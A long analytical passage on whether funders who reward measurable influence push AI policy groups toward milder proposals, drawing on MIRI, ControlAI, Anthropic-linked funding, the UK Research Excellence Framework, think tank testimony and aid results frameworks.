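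The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, did not adapt its conclusions to the new government. In May 2025 its researchers published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, addressed partly to the American national security community. The paper considers several paths for AI development, including one with light regulation like today's and one in which countries use sabotage to slow each other down. It concludes that every path except an eventual halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

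MIRI's immediate requests are easier to accept than its conclusion. It asks officials to answer some research questions, prepare for international agreements and build the ability to halt dangerous AI work. An official could agree to build that ability without agreeing to use it. This seems a good way to compromise, because MIRI asks for less at first without hiding what it thinks will eventually be necessary.

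### ControlAI counts its influence and keeps its demand

ControlAI is a difficult case for the theory, because it publishes measures of its influence but asks for something most governments don't want. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026), the group told potential donors that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States by March 2026, with fewer than 15 staff. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign. The group says it always spoke plainly about extinction.

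The British figures look less radical when compared with what the lawmakers signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reproduces the full statement. In it, the lawmakers say that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and note that scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They ask the British government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they don't ask for a ban. Since the government had already promised this regulation, members of the governing party could sign with little conflict with their party.

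ControlAI and its allies have made stronger demands elsewhere, and later in Britain.

| Place | Demand | Recorded support |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, statement from December 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful systems | 125 lawmakers by May 2026, 32 of them in the devolved legislatures |
| Britain, amendment of March 2026 | Power for a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency | 11 MPs as co-sponsors |
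| Britain, bill debated in September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence | More than 70 MPs and peers |
| Canada, campaign statement | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence | A group of MPs and senators from several parties |
| United States, briefings since mid-2025 | A global prohibition | Over 100 members of Congress and staff briefed, though this doesn't mean they agreed |

The Canadian wording comes from AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, and the American figure comes from ControlAI. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed both the British amendment and the bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes another such bill in the United States.

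One reading of the table is that ControlAI chose mild wording in Britain so that more people would sign. A group that shows donors its number of signatures has an obvious reason to want more of them. Another reading is that it was building up to the unwelcome demand. In the comments on his essay, Alfour says he wants a series of public political actions "of increasing difficulty and importance". The order of events in Britain fits that plan but doesn't prove that the first statement helped. Lawmakers might have supported a ban by September anyway, because AI had become more frightening.

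People also disagree about how impressive the numbers are. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI signed up about 94 lawmakers a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign, and 87 for the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the EU. The paper found that ControlAI did this with about three parliamentary advisers and no existing contacts. Its two authors disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. The campaigns also asked for very different commitments, so the ranking is only rough.

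A sceptical commenter on Alfour's essay counted 35 MPs, about 5 percent of the House of Commons, among the 112 lawmakers who had signed by then. Noting that 33 MPs had signed another motion, the commenter concluded that getting this many signatures on a statement critical of AI wasn't very hard. A different commenter distinguished easy political acts, such as signing a vague statement, from hard ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. On this view, a lawmaker will do the easy ones after a short briefing but the hard ones only after being thoroughly persuaded.

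The British government's response supports that distinction. By the time Stan (2026) reported on the lawmakers' letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the government had already said that a ban was not the right approach. A funder who counted briefings or signatures would have rated ControlAI highly, while one who counted adopted recommendations would have given it no credit for its main demand. Whether rewarding influence penalises a radical group therefore depends on the measure. The closer the measure is to an actual decision, the more the decision-maker's preferences affect the score.

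ControlAI's persistence is also better evidence about advocacy than about research, because the organisation's job is to win support for a position it already holds. A research group should not be praised as courageous for keeping the same conclusion for years regardless of what it finds.

### How AI companies can reward agreement

AI companies can also encourage policy organisations to be agreeable by adopting their proposals, giving them access or large sums of money, or hiring their staff. Some of these rewards would also count as measured influence when an organisation next applied for a grant.

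The simplest evidence of an organisation's influence is a company adopting its proposal. GovAI, for example, reported in 2024 that company safety policies had drawn on its work. But companies prefer cheap safety measures. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that critics see motivated reasoning in this. Karnofsky may still be right, because a cheap safeguard that every company adopts prevents more accidents than an expensive one that none adopts. However, an organisation hoping for adoptions may stop working out what the expensive safeguard would have to be.

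Access matters most to groups that test or review AI systems, because they often need a company's cooperation. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 recommends that major companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. This removes one source of pressure, but reviewers know that a company that chooses its own reviewer can still pick a more lenient one next time.

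Karnofsky, who had funded AI policy work, joined Anthropic to work on its responsible scaling policy and on planning for more advanced systems (Fortune, 2025). A researcher who hoped for a similar job might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. But Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his move is weak evidence that companies reward agreeable research with jobs. Companies also hire policy researchers for their expertise, and many researchers accept because they believe they can make AI safer from inside a company.

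Donations from staff and founders could soon matter more than the other rewards. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer estimated the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had given away. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might review the company.

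Transformer expected donations from AI company employees to benefit groups that run evaluations or design practical rules. It expected groups such as PauseAI and MIRI to get little, and didn't expect the money to go to groups that want less regulation. If so, the donations would favour groups with middle positions, which support rules strict enough to satisfy people who worry about AI but not so strict that they close the company. Much of this is still a forecast, and employees who think their own industry is dangerous may donate differently.

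Organisations that might receive this money have different rules about accepting it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of leading AI companies. A strict rule protects an organisation from some kinds of pressure, but it can't help much if most of the organisation's other donors share the AI companies' outlook.

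Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is weak evidence about its motives, because she infers them from the refusal and Coefficient Giving could easily have other reasons. Its staff may think that protests for a pause won't work, or that a pause would do harm. Coefficient Giving has also admitted that too much of the field's money comes from one place, and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

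### The allegations about Anthropic's allies

In September 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative American outlet, published an investigation titled *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Crozier alleged that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that publicise AI's possible harms. One target was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI companies and policy.

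Public grant records support part of this. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants since 2022, of which 89 percent came from Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky is another link to Anthropic, through Open Philanthropy. So the Center does depend on people and institutions with ties to Anthropic.

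Tarbell's stated policy contradicts the narrower charge that Anthropic pays for its journalism. Tarbell says it refuses money from companies that develop the most advanced AI, and currently refuses personal donations from their employees. The policy appears in Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, so the source is not independent, but the grant records are consistent with it because they don't list Anthropic among the biggest funders.

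The allegation is that Anthropic's friends pay for too much alarm about AI, so even if every link in it is correct, it doesn't show that anybody softened anything. Showing distortion would require an example, such as a story about Anthropic that an editor dropped, or a consistent difference between how Tarbell's fellows cover Anthropic and its rivals. Shared funding makes it reasonable to look for such examples, but shared beliefs would explain the same grants equally well.

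### Proposals that companies like are not always weak

A company's approval is a fair but imperfect sign that a proposal is weak. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* argues that good regulation will cost AI companies money, so regulation they like won't be good. This reasoning fails when a strict rule hurts a company's competitors more than the company itself.

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself. It can produce rules that are too strict for newcomers, as well as rules that are too weak for everyone. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule, even if the rule also prevented serious accidents.

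In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The argument became more heated in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, although he still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called this plan regulatory capture too.

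Critics on both the right and the left suspected a financial motive. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that Anthropic needed to keep its place in what was effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing extremely fast. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending so much that money could be the real reason for a slowdown. Amodei may both believe what he says and benefit from it. Whether the government should be able to block a dangerous training run doesn't depend on his motives.

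Industry money supports both stricter and lighter AI regulation. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic pledged the money to Public First, an advocacy group that backs candidates who want safety rules. A rival political fund, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Anthropic (2026) later doubled its support to $40 million and said the money could be used only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. According to the AI newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI has denied funding or being affiliated with Leading the Future.

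A policy organisation that wants to please a company has to choose which one. It might please Anthropic by supporting mandatory testing, or the donors to Leading the Future by opposing it. To judge whether the organisation has softened a proposal, we have to look at what the proposal would require, who would have to comply and what the organisation would otherwise have recommended.

### What a proper test would compare

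A good test would begin with a change in how one funder awards its grants. Imagine ten organisations whose main funder starts to reward adopted recommendations, and ten similar ones whose funders don't. Reviewers who don't know which group a report came from, or when its authors wrote it, rate how strict its proposals are from 0 to 10. Suppose the average falls from 7 to 4 in the first group and from 7 to 6 in the second. The estimated effect of the new reward is then

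(4 − 7) − (6 − 7) = −2 points.

Researchers need the second group because a new government or a new discovery about AI could have changed everyone's proposals. Without it, the funder would seem to have caused the whole fall of 3 points. The estimate would still be wrong if the funder introduced the reward because it already thought its grantees were too radical, so researchers would also want to know whether the two groups' proposals were moving in the same direction before the reward.

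Confidential interviews could help show whether researchers softened their proposals or sincerely believed in them. The interviewer would ask each researcher what they would recommend if officials had to accept it, then compare the answer with their published proposal. A gap would show that acceptability had affected the proposal. To find out whether funding caused the gap, the study would have to compare researchers who had secure core funding with those approaching a renewal. Drafts and emails would be better evidence than memories, if organisations were willing to share them.

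The reviewers would also have to judge accuracy, because a milder report can be a better one. They could check whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the authors mention serious objections, and whether they tell officials about risks their proposal would leave in place. If the proposals became less strict but the reports stayed as accurate, the researchers might just have learned more about government.

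Finally, the test would have to include organisations that closed. Suppose eight of ten groups have a score of 5 and two have a score of 9, for an average of 5.8. If the two strictest lose their funding and close, the average falls to 5 even though no group has changed its proposals. A study of only the surviving groups would find no softening and would leave out closed groups such as the Center for AI Policy.

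## What happened when universities and think tanks were paid for impact?

Britain pays its universities partly according to the difference their research makes outside academia. Every seven or eight years, the Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades research in every subject. According to REF 2029 (2026), the team that runs the next round, the grades guide the allocation of around £2 billion of public money a year. This is probably the largest scheme that ties research funding to demonstrated influence. There is much less evidence about think tanks, and most of it is testimony.

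### How a case study becomes money

For each subject, a university submits research outputs (mostly papers and books), a description of its research environment and a few *impact case studies*. Each case study is a short account of how particular research led to a change, such as a new law or a better treatment. Panels of academics and outside experts give each one between zero and four stars, based on its reach and significance. Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact* defines reach as how many and what kinds of people benefited, and significance as how much better off they were.

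Under the rules in REF 2029 (2025), a university chooses six case studies for a department with 100 researchers. These should be the department's strongest and needn't represent the rest of its work. The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the claimed impact, meaning that the impact would not have happened without it, or would have been much smaller. The panels mostly have to judge this from the university's own account, because they see the corroborating sources only in an audit. Several universities can also claim the same impact, much as three AI policy groups claimed a connection to the same parts of the AI Action Plan.

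In England, UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* explains how the national research funder turns grades into money. Impact determines a quarter of the main research grant. That grant was £1,303 million in 2025–26, according to Research England (2025), so impact decided the distribution of about £325 million. A department's share depends on its number of researchers, its subject, whether it is in London, and a quality score:

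4 × (share of case studies with four stars) + 1 × (share with three stars).

Lower grades earn nothing. A department with two four-star case studies and one three-star case study scores 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3. If one of the four-star studies had received two stars instead, the score would be 1.67, and the department would lose about 44 percent of its impact money.

| | 2014 round | 2021 round | 2029 round |
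|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of impact in the overall grade | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Typical yearly value of a four-star case study | £46,000 | £110,000 in medicine, science and engineering; £60,000 in social sciences, arts and humanities | Not yet known |
| Minimum quality of the research behind it | Two stars | Two stars | None |

The 2014 value comes from Fast Track Impact (2017), a company that trains researchers, and the 2021 values come from Collett (2024), in *What is the value of four star REF outputs*. The two sources used different methods, so the increase is only approximate. For comparison, Simon Kerridge estimated that a four-star research output brought in around £10,000 a year after the 2021 round. Collett, who manages case studies in an engineering faculty, tells researchers what a case study is worth because it helps get their cooperation.

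The REF allows more time for research to have an impact than most grantmakers do. For the 2029 round, the impact must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028, but the research can date from as early as 2008. A university can also resubmit a case study if the research is still having an effect, and Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, notes that the final rules no longer require universities to flag resubmitted case studies separately.

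Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski, who help run the REF, told universities in *REF 2029 Town Hall* (2026) that the exercise "inevitably drives behaviour" because money depends on it.

### Tidier stories

The government chose written case studies over numerical indicators partly because influence takes so many forms. In *Governing by narratives*, Bandola-Gill and Smith (2021) examined whether academics used the freedom this format gave them. They read 66 public health, sociology and history case studies from the 2014 round, which came from the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring universities in each subject. They also ran two focus groups and 12 interviews at one large research university, with 24 participants in all.

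They found only four kinds of story. In a problem-solving story, research fixes something that was going wrong. In a tool-building story, researchers make something that officials can use, such as an economic model. In a public engagement story, people learn about a subject they knew little about. In a reframing story, research changes how people understand a problem. For example, researchers at Lancaster University argued that climate policy should pay less attention to individual attitudes and more to shared social practices.

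| Kind of story | High-scoring universities (42 case studies) | Low-scoring universities (24 case studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 23 (55%) | 8 (33%) |
| Tool-building | 8 (19%) | 5 (21%) |
| Public engagement | 6 (14%) | 8 (33%) |
| Reframing | 5 (12%) | 3 (13%) |

High-scoring universities also ended 90 percent of their case studies with numbers, compared with 54 percent at low-scoring universities. Participants said a good case study needed a clear path from the research to a specific, well-documented change, but they didn't think influence usually worked like that. One physicist described an accidental discovery that a company declined to patent, but that led to much larger hard drives ten years later.

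Universities encouraged tidy case studies by running workshops on how to write them, circulating successful examples and reviewing drafts before choosing which to submit.

This is good evidence that payment changed how academics described their influence, but it doesn't show that they changed their research. A scientist can make a discovery by accident and later write it up as if it had been planned. The four categories are also broad, and other researchers might have sorted the same stories into six or seven.

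### Does critical research lose out?

Bandola-Gill and Smith's participants said universities left out reframing stories more often than any other kind, because these stories seemed risky and didn't fit the usual idea of a good case study. Academics in sociology, geography and politics, whose work often challenges current policy, also reported that they struggled to achieve influence they could document.

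The panels may not have penalised reframing stories. These made up about the same share of case studies at high-scoring and low-scoring universities, so this small sample shows no sign that they earned worse grades. But if universities submitted only their best reframing stories, equal grades could still hide a bias. The REF doesn't publish grades for individual case studies, so outsiders can't check directly.

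The payment formula doesn't always favour caution either. Suppose an unusual case study has a 40 percent chance of four stars and will otherwise get two, which earns nothing. Its expected contribution to the quality score is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, more than the 1 point from a certain three stars. The university should leave it out only if it has something better, which it often will, since a department can submit only a few case studies. For example, a conventional story with a 60 percent chance of four stars and a 40 percent chance of three is worth 2.8 points.

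Reframing stories aren't necessarily unwelcome, though. One in the sample, from King's College London, was about introducing historical thinking to policymaking, which few ministers would find threatening. A problem-solving study can be much less welcome if a minister has denied the problem. The findings therefore show more about influence that is hard to document than about influence that officials resist.

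The REF can reward some unwelcome research, because its definition of impact includes preventing harm. A study that persuaded a government to drop a dangerous plan would qualify. If the government went ahead anyway, the same study would earn nothing as a case study, even if it was right.

### Harm that no university reports

The REF also leaves out research that influenced people for the worse. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The claim was false, but many parents stopped vaccinating their children. Few papers have changed so many people's behaviour, but no university would submit it as a case study.

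In *Grimpact*, Derrick and Benneworth (2019) use the title word for cases like this, in which research harms society. They argue that the impact agenda contains an "implicit optimism", because its definitions emphasise benefits. They say policymakers treat any change they can count as positive, whatever its actual effect. An earlier conference paper by Derrick, Faria and colleagues (2018), *Towards characterising negative impact*, used case studies to classify such harm, and pointed out that assessors often can't foresee it when they grade the research. These case studies were chosen because they went badly, so they can't show how common such harm is.

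Suppose two departments each submit three case studies, each worth 10 units of benefit, but the second department also gave advice that did 40 units of harm. The panel would give them the same grade, although the first did 30 units of good and the second did 10 units of harm overall. An AI policy funder who asks grantees for their top accomplishments will have the same problem. It matters more in AI policy, where funders are often unsure whether a policy will reduce risk or increase it.

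### Evidence that the system works

Official evaluations are much more favourable. Before the 2014 round, a pilot at 29 institutions produced broadly positive findings about the flexibility of case studies, and a government-commissioned review in 2016 recommended keeping them. After the 2021 round, Research England and UKRI paid RAND Europe (2023) to analyse the new case studies. RAND's summary, *What the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies Can Reveal About UK Research* (2023), reports "rich and varied impacts". Universities had picked their best stories, so any other finding would have been surprising. The analysis is evidence that a lot of British research is useful, but it can't show whether payment made it more useful or what academics stopped doing.

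Some evidence also counts against the idea that panels reward good storytelling. Fast Track Impact's *Using narratives for research impact assessment is less problematic* draws on a doctoral study that compared high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from 2014. It separates differences in content, which the panels are supposed to reward, from differences in language, and concludes that critics exaggerate the differences in language. On this view, a case study with numbers at the end may score well because the researchers achieved something measurable.

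Katherine Smith and her colleagues found that most objections to the impact system concern particular features of it and not the idea that science should benefit society. RSE, Scotland's national academy, quotes their book in its *Rethinking Policy Impact literature review* (2022). In *Telling Tales of Impact* (2021), Smith, Bandola-Gill and colleagues add that the reform was "not all bad news to all people". Smith and Stewart's *We need to talk about impact* describes the response of social policy academics as "remarkably muted", although they might have been expected to welcome money for useful research.

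Times Higher Education's *Impact broke academy only culture change can fix it* cites a 2020 survey of more than 4,000 British researchers by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Three quarters said the impact agenda was stifling their creativity, and over half felt under pressure to meet REF targets. These answers describe how researchers felt, and nobody knows what the same people would have said about a system that paid only for publications.

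Paying for publications can cause worse problems. Lithuania gave universities money for papers in journals listed in international databases. Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback* describes the results, using publication data and 57 interviews. From 2009, several Lithuanian universities got their own journals listed, so papers in them counted as international. The government tightened its criteria and later suspended some journals. Universities responded by paying researchers to publish in higher-ranked foreign journals.

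British universities can't improve their impact grades as mechanically, because a panel reads each case study. Szomszor and Adie found almost no relationship between those grades and policy citations in politics and law, so a university that collected more citations in those fields would have little reason to expect a better grade. Expert judgement therefore seems to prevent the crudest Goodhart effects, even if it also encourages academics to write what they think the experts want.

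The Lithuanian researchers put much of the blame on a small group of senior academics who were researchers, evaluators and policymakers at once, and who shaped the criteria to suit themselves. AI policy is also a small field in which the same few people advise funders, run organisations and review proposals, so better criteria alone may not be enough there either.

### Choosing an audience before writing the report

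Think tanks have no equivalent of the REF, so the best evidence comes from people who work in them. Kareem Makhlouf co-founded the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington with a single donor. In *The drive to impact starts downstream* (On Think Tanks, 2026), he describes how the institute pursues influence.

Makhlouf, who had spent almost 18 years at the World Bank and the European Commission, first tried the logical framework that aid agencies use, but the staff didn't adopt it. He also considered a British think tank's four-stage scheme, but that didn't suit the institute either. The scheme gives the least weight to raising awareness, more to getting cited or invited to discussions, more again to having work acknowledged in policy debates, and the most to changing policy.

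Under its current method, staff identify the policymakers who would be a report's main audience before anyone commissions it. They then find out what those policymakers care about, whom they can influence and how likely they are to support the work. The answers also have to fit the institute's principles and mission. Staff plan publications, events and campaigns only after these steps. Once the report is out, they try to "check as many boxes as we can", including media coverage, briefings for senior officials, new legislation and repeat business.

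This is unusually direct evidence that a think tank considers acceptability when it decides what to work on. If no policymaker seems likely to support a report, the institute may never write it, like the two unwelcome proposals in the earlier example.

But Makhlouf doesn't say that the institute has dropped a topic for this reason or changes its findings to suit its audience. A researcher could use the same method to find a senator willing to hear unwelcome findings. Makhlouf also doesn't say that the donor asked for any of this. The institute seems to have developed the method itself, because it wanted to have influence and to know whether it had any. His account therefore supports the claim that organisations adapt to measures of influence, but not that funders make them do it.

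Makhlouf also thinks that analysts used to concentrate on their subjects, but now also build relationships, negotiate contracts, manage projects and spend a lot of time raising money. He presents this as a change think tanks must adapt to. These added tasks may leave analysts less time to check their work, as in the multitask model.

### What economists told Brookings

Some economists blame their funders. After a World Bank economist argued that funders misunderstand how research affects policy, he published some of the replies he received in Brookings' *(re) Searching for impact*. In the harshest, Avinash Kishore Shahi of the International Food Policy Research Institute wrote that researchers can demonstrate impact without engaging with policy at all, as long as a friendly official will cite or praise them in writing. He said researchers win over such officials by entertaining them, taking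 them to attractive places and paying the officials' retired colleagues.

If this is common, researchers are buying evidence of influence they don't have. Their findings could still be honest, but funders would be rewarding them for their hospitality. However, Shahi gave no names or figures, and people who write in about a blog post are more likely than most to feel strongly about it.

Manoj Mohanan, an economist at Duke University, thought donors went wrong by judging two types of research in the same way. The first type tests whether a policy works or which of two policies works better, and it is reasonable to ask whether policymakers used the answer. The second investigates an underlying mechanism, such as how people respond to incentives, and is mainly for other researchers. In AI policy, a comparison of two reporting rules belongs to the first type, while a study of why AI systems deceive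 their users belongs to the second. A funder who expected both to produce briefings within a year would undervalue the study of deception.

The post also answers the objection that researchers who don't have to show impact are accountable to nobody. It says other academics should judge the value of research. It admits that this can produce fads, because people tend to choose judges like themselves, but argues that it is still better than the alternatives. That is a fair defence for academic economics, but a think tank that asks for money to change policy can't reasonably expect its donors to ignore whether policy changed.

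### When the donor has something to lose

Pressure to show influence differs from pressure by a donor who dislikes a conclusion. The best-known recent example of the second kind involved Google and New America, a Washington think tank. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran New America's programme on monopolies, publicly praised the fine and urged American regulators to be equally tough.

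Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. That August, The New York Times reported that Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and that she had soon afterwards told Lynn his programme would have to leave. Slaughter and Google both denied that Google was responsible. Slaughter said the programme had to leave because Lynn refused to work openly with his colleagues.

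Journalists and politicians were paying more and more attention to Lynn's work, and if Google did want him gone, that was why. A funder who measured influence by press coverage and invitations would probably have wanted to give him more money.

A foundation that rewards measured influence may have no stake in the conclusions of the research it funds. It could privately agree that governments should halt dangerous AI training and still stop funding a group that proposes this, because no ministry has taken up the idea. In that case the bias comes from the ministries' preferences.

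Donors with a stake in the findings and donors who ask for measurable influence therefore pose different problems, which need different remedies. If a think tank publishes a list of its donors, readers can see that Google paid for research on monopolies and be suspicious. The same list wouldn't reveal that a disinterested foundation had asked the think tank to get its recommendations adopted. An AI policy organisation that refuses all money from AI companies may likewise still have to please officials to get its next grant.

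### How far the comparison applies to AI policy

A British university that neglected its research to pursue influence would probably lose money, because REF 2029 grades research outputs and impact separately and gives outputs 55 percent of the overall grade and impact 25 percent. But an AI policy funder impressed by an organisation's access may never ask an independent expert whether its reports are correct.

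The protection in the REF has become weaker, though. In rounds up to 2021, the research behind a case study had to be of at least two-star quality. For 2029 it only has to count as research. The REF team made this change to reduce paperwork and to recognise that valuable influence can come from more modest work. The outputs behind a case study also needn't be among those the university submits for grading, so panels will judge the overall quality of a department's research but may not judge the particular study that a minister relied on.

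Individual academics also have much less at stake than the staff of a small think tank. The money from a case study goes to the university, and most academics keep their salaries whether or not their work becomes a case study. At the hypothetical Harbour Institute, all three researchers may lose their jobs if the foundation doesn't renew its grant. They have only two years to show results, while a British academic's research can take almost 20 years to have an effect and still count.

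These differences suggest that a given reward for influence would distort research more at a small AI policy organisation than at a university. A department of 100 people can also draw its six case studies from a few colleagues and leave everyone else to study whatever they like, but an institute with three researchers can't. However, an AI policy funder can choose to renew a grant for an excellent report that nobody has used, whereas the REF applies a fixed formula to every university.

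## What does development aid show about results frameworks?

Aid agencies have tied money to measured results for decades, and outsiders can check the results of some of their projects. Aid therefore offers better evidence than AI policy about what happens when funders set targets. The evidence from aid suggests that results frameworks work best for tasks like vaccination, where a simple count comes close to the real goal. They work worse for projects that try to change institutions or policies, as AI policy organisations do.

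### How a logframe works

Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), which ran most British aid until 2020, used logframes to plan and monitor its programmes. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the watchdog for British aid, explains how to read one in *DFID's approach to delivering impact* (2015). Every step from activities to impact depends on assumptions, so a project that delivers its outputs will achieve its outcome if those assumptions hold. Each indicator has a baseline (its value at the start) and a target.

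The table fills in the outcome row for two invented projects. One is a vaccination project in a district with 10,000 one-year-olds, and the other is the Harbour Institute's grant for work on incident reporting.

| | Vaccination project | Policy research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | More young children have protection against measles | The ministry makes better rules on reporting AI incidents |
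| Indicator | Share of one-year-olds vaccinated | Number of the Institute's recommendations adopted |
| Baseline | 60% | 0 |
| Target after two years | 80% | 3 |
| Source of evidence | Household survey | Text of the new rules |
| Main assumptions | Clinics keep the vaccine cold | The recommendations are right, and the ministry would not have adopted them anyway |

An outsider can check both indicators, by surveying families in the district or by comparing the new rules with the Institute's report. The two cases differ in their assumptions. Medical research has already shown that the measles vaccine works, so if the project hits its target, 2,000 more children a year get a vaccine that protects most of them. The remaining assumption is that the clinic keeps the vaccine cold, which an inspector can test by putting a thermometer in the fridge.

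The Institute's assumptions are harder to test than the vaccination project's. Three adopted recommendations could be good rules, bad rules, or rules that civil servants had already drafted. Vaccination might also have risen without the project, but an evaluator could compare the district with similar ones nearby. The Institute has only one ministry to work with, so an evaluator has no similar case to compare.

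### From the Paris Declaration to think tanks

Bressan and Hoxtell trace the demand for evidence of results in think tank funding to the 2005 Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, in which donor and recipient countries agreed on principles with measurable targets. In their account, the Declaration shifted attention from counting activities to showing changes that a project had plausibly caused. The approach then spread to think tanks, as large foundations and public funders began to consider "return on investment" and "value for money" when deciding whom to fund. The German aid ministry paid for their study.

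The think tank staff interviewed said that logframes and performance indicators could help an organisation plan work that was more likely to have an effect, and could improve its reputation. But they said these tools also encouraged staff to count outputs, which the Declaration was supposed to discourage.

The trend predates the Declaration. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency USAID for almost five years until January 2006, traces it to Robert McNamara. McNamara brought management by numbers from the Ford Motor Company to the American defence department in the 1960s, and then to the World Bank. There is little sign that AI policy funders copied aid agencies, since the large funders don't appear to set targets of this kind.

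### Do the most measurable programmes change the least?

Natsios divides USAID's work into delivering goods and services, building institutions, and discussing reforms with governments. An agency can count the children it vaccinates and largely controls whether it reaches them. A health ministry that could run its own vaccinations would be worth more in the long run, but building one takes years and depends on local officials. He concludes that the programmes "most precisely and easily measured are the least transformational". In his view, auditors, budget officials and Congress kept demanding figures, so money moved to the kinds of work that could be measured.

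He notes that health programmes grew from about 6 percent of the American aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance got 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. He also says USAID reduced its support for think tanks in developing countries because they had difficulty producing measurable outcomes.

These trends fit Natsios's argument but don't prove it. Health spending also rose because of the AIDS epidemic and, as he acknowledges, because no interest group opposes fighting disease. He found no research on how the reporting rules had affected American aid, so he relied heavily on his own and his colleagues' experience. As a former head of USAID, he also had reason to resent its auditors.

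Some of his own examples contradict the strong version of his claim. To show that governance programmes work, he cites a statistical study of USAID's spending on democracy between 1985 and 2005. The spending improved countries' scores on two democracy indexes, although the improvement often took several years. He also reports that Norman Borlaug, the architect of the Green Revolution in farming, saved 300 million lives. Few projects have been more transformational, yet its result was counted, about four decades later. These examples better support a weaker claim, that valuable programmes often take longer to show results than a funder is willing to wait.

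The example closest to AI policy is Hernando de Soto, a Peruvian economist who studied property rights for the poor. Between 1982 and 2002, his research centre got more than 90 percent of its budget from USAID. His work started debates in many developing countries and led to a United Nations commission. Natsios asks how anybody could quantify a debate about ideas. Still, a funder who measured influence would have rated de Soto very highly. When evaluators tested some of his main findings in the field, they did not find all the effects he had predicted, but they did find some benefits he hadn't expected. Those evaluations are much better evidence of whether he was right than the commission is.

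### What the watchdog found in British aid

ICAI had more evidence than Natsios. It drew on 44 of its earlier reports, for which it had made 67 field visits, and added case studies of British aid to Rwanda, Ethiopia and Pakistan. It examined 18 programmes in detail and interviewed over 400 of the people they were meant to help.

ICAI gave one of its two best ratings in 63 percent of the reports in which it rated impact, and it did not conclude that British aid was failing. But it suspected that DFID's staff increasingly achieved impact "in spite of the tools and processes established to manage results".

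Many logframes had a large gap between what a programme did and what it was supposed to achieve. Ten of the 18 had impact statements that were too ambitious. One small climate programme in Rwanda was intended to create wealth and reduce poverty across the country through low-carbon growth. Contractors have little reason to think about a goal they can't hope to affect. When ICAI asked one contractor what DFID meant by "impact", the contractor replied, "It doesn't come up very often."

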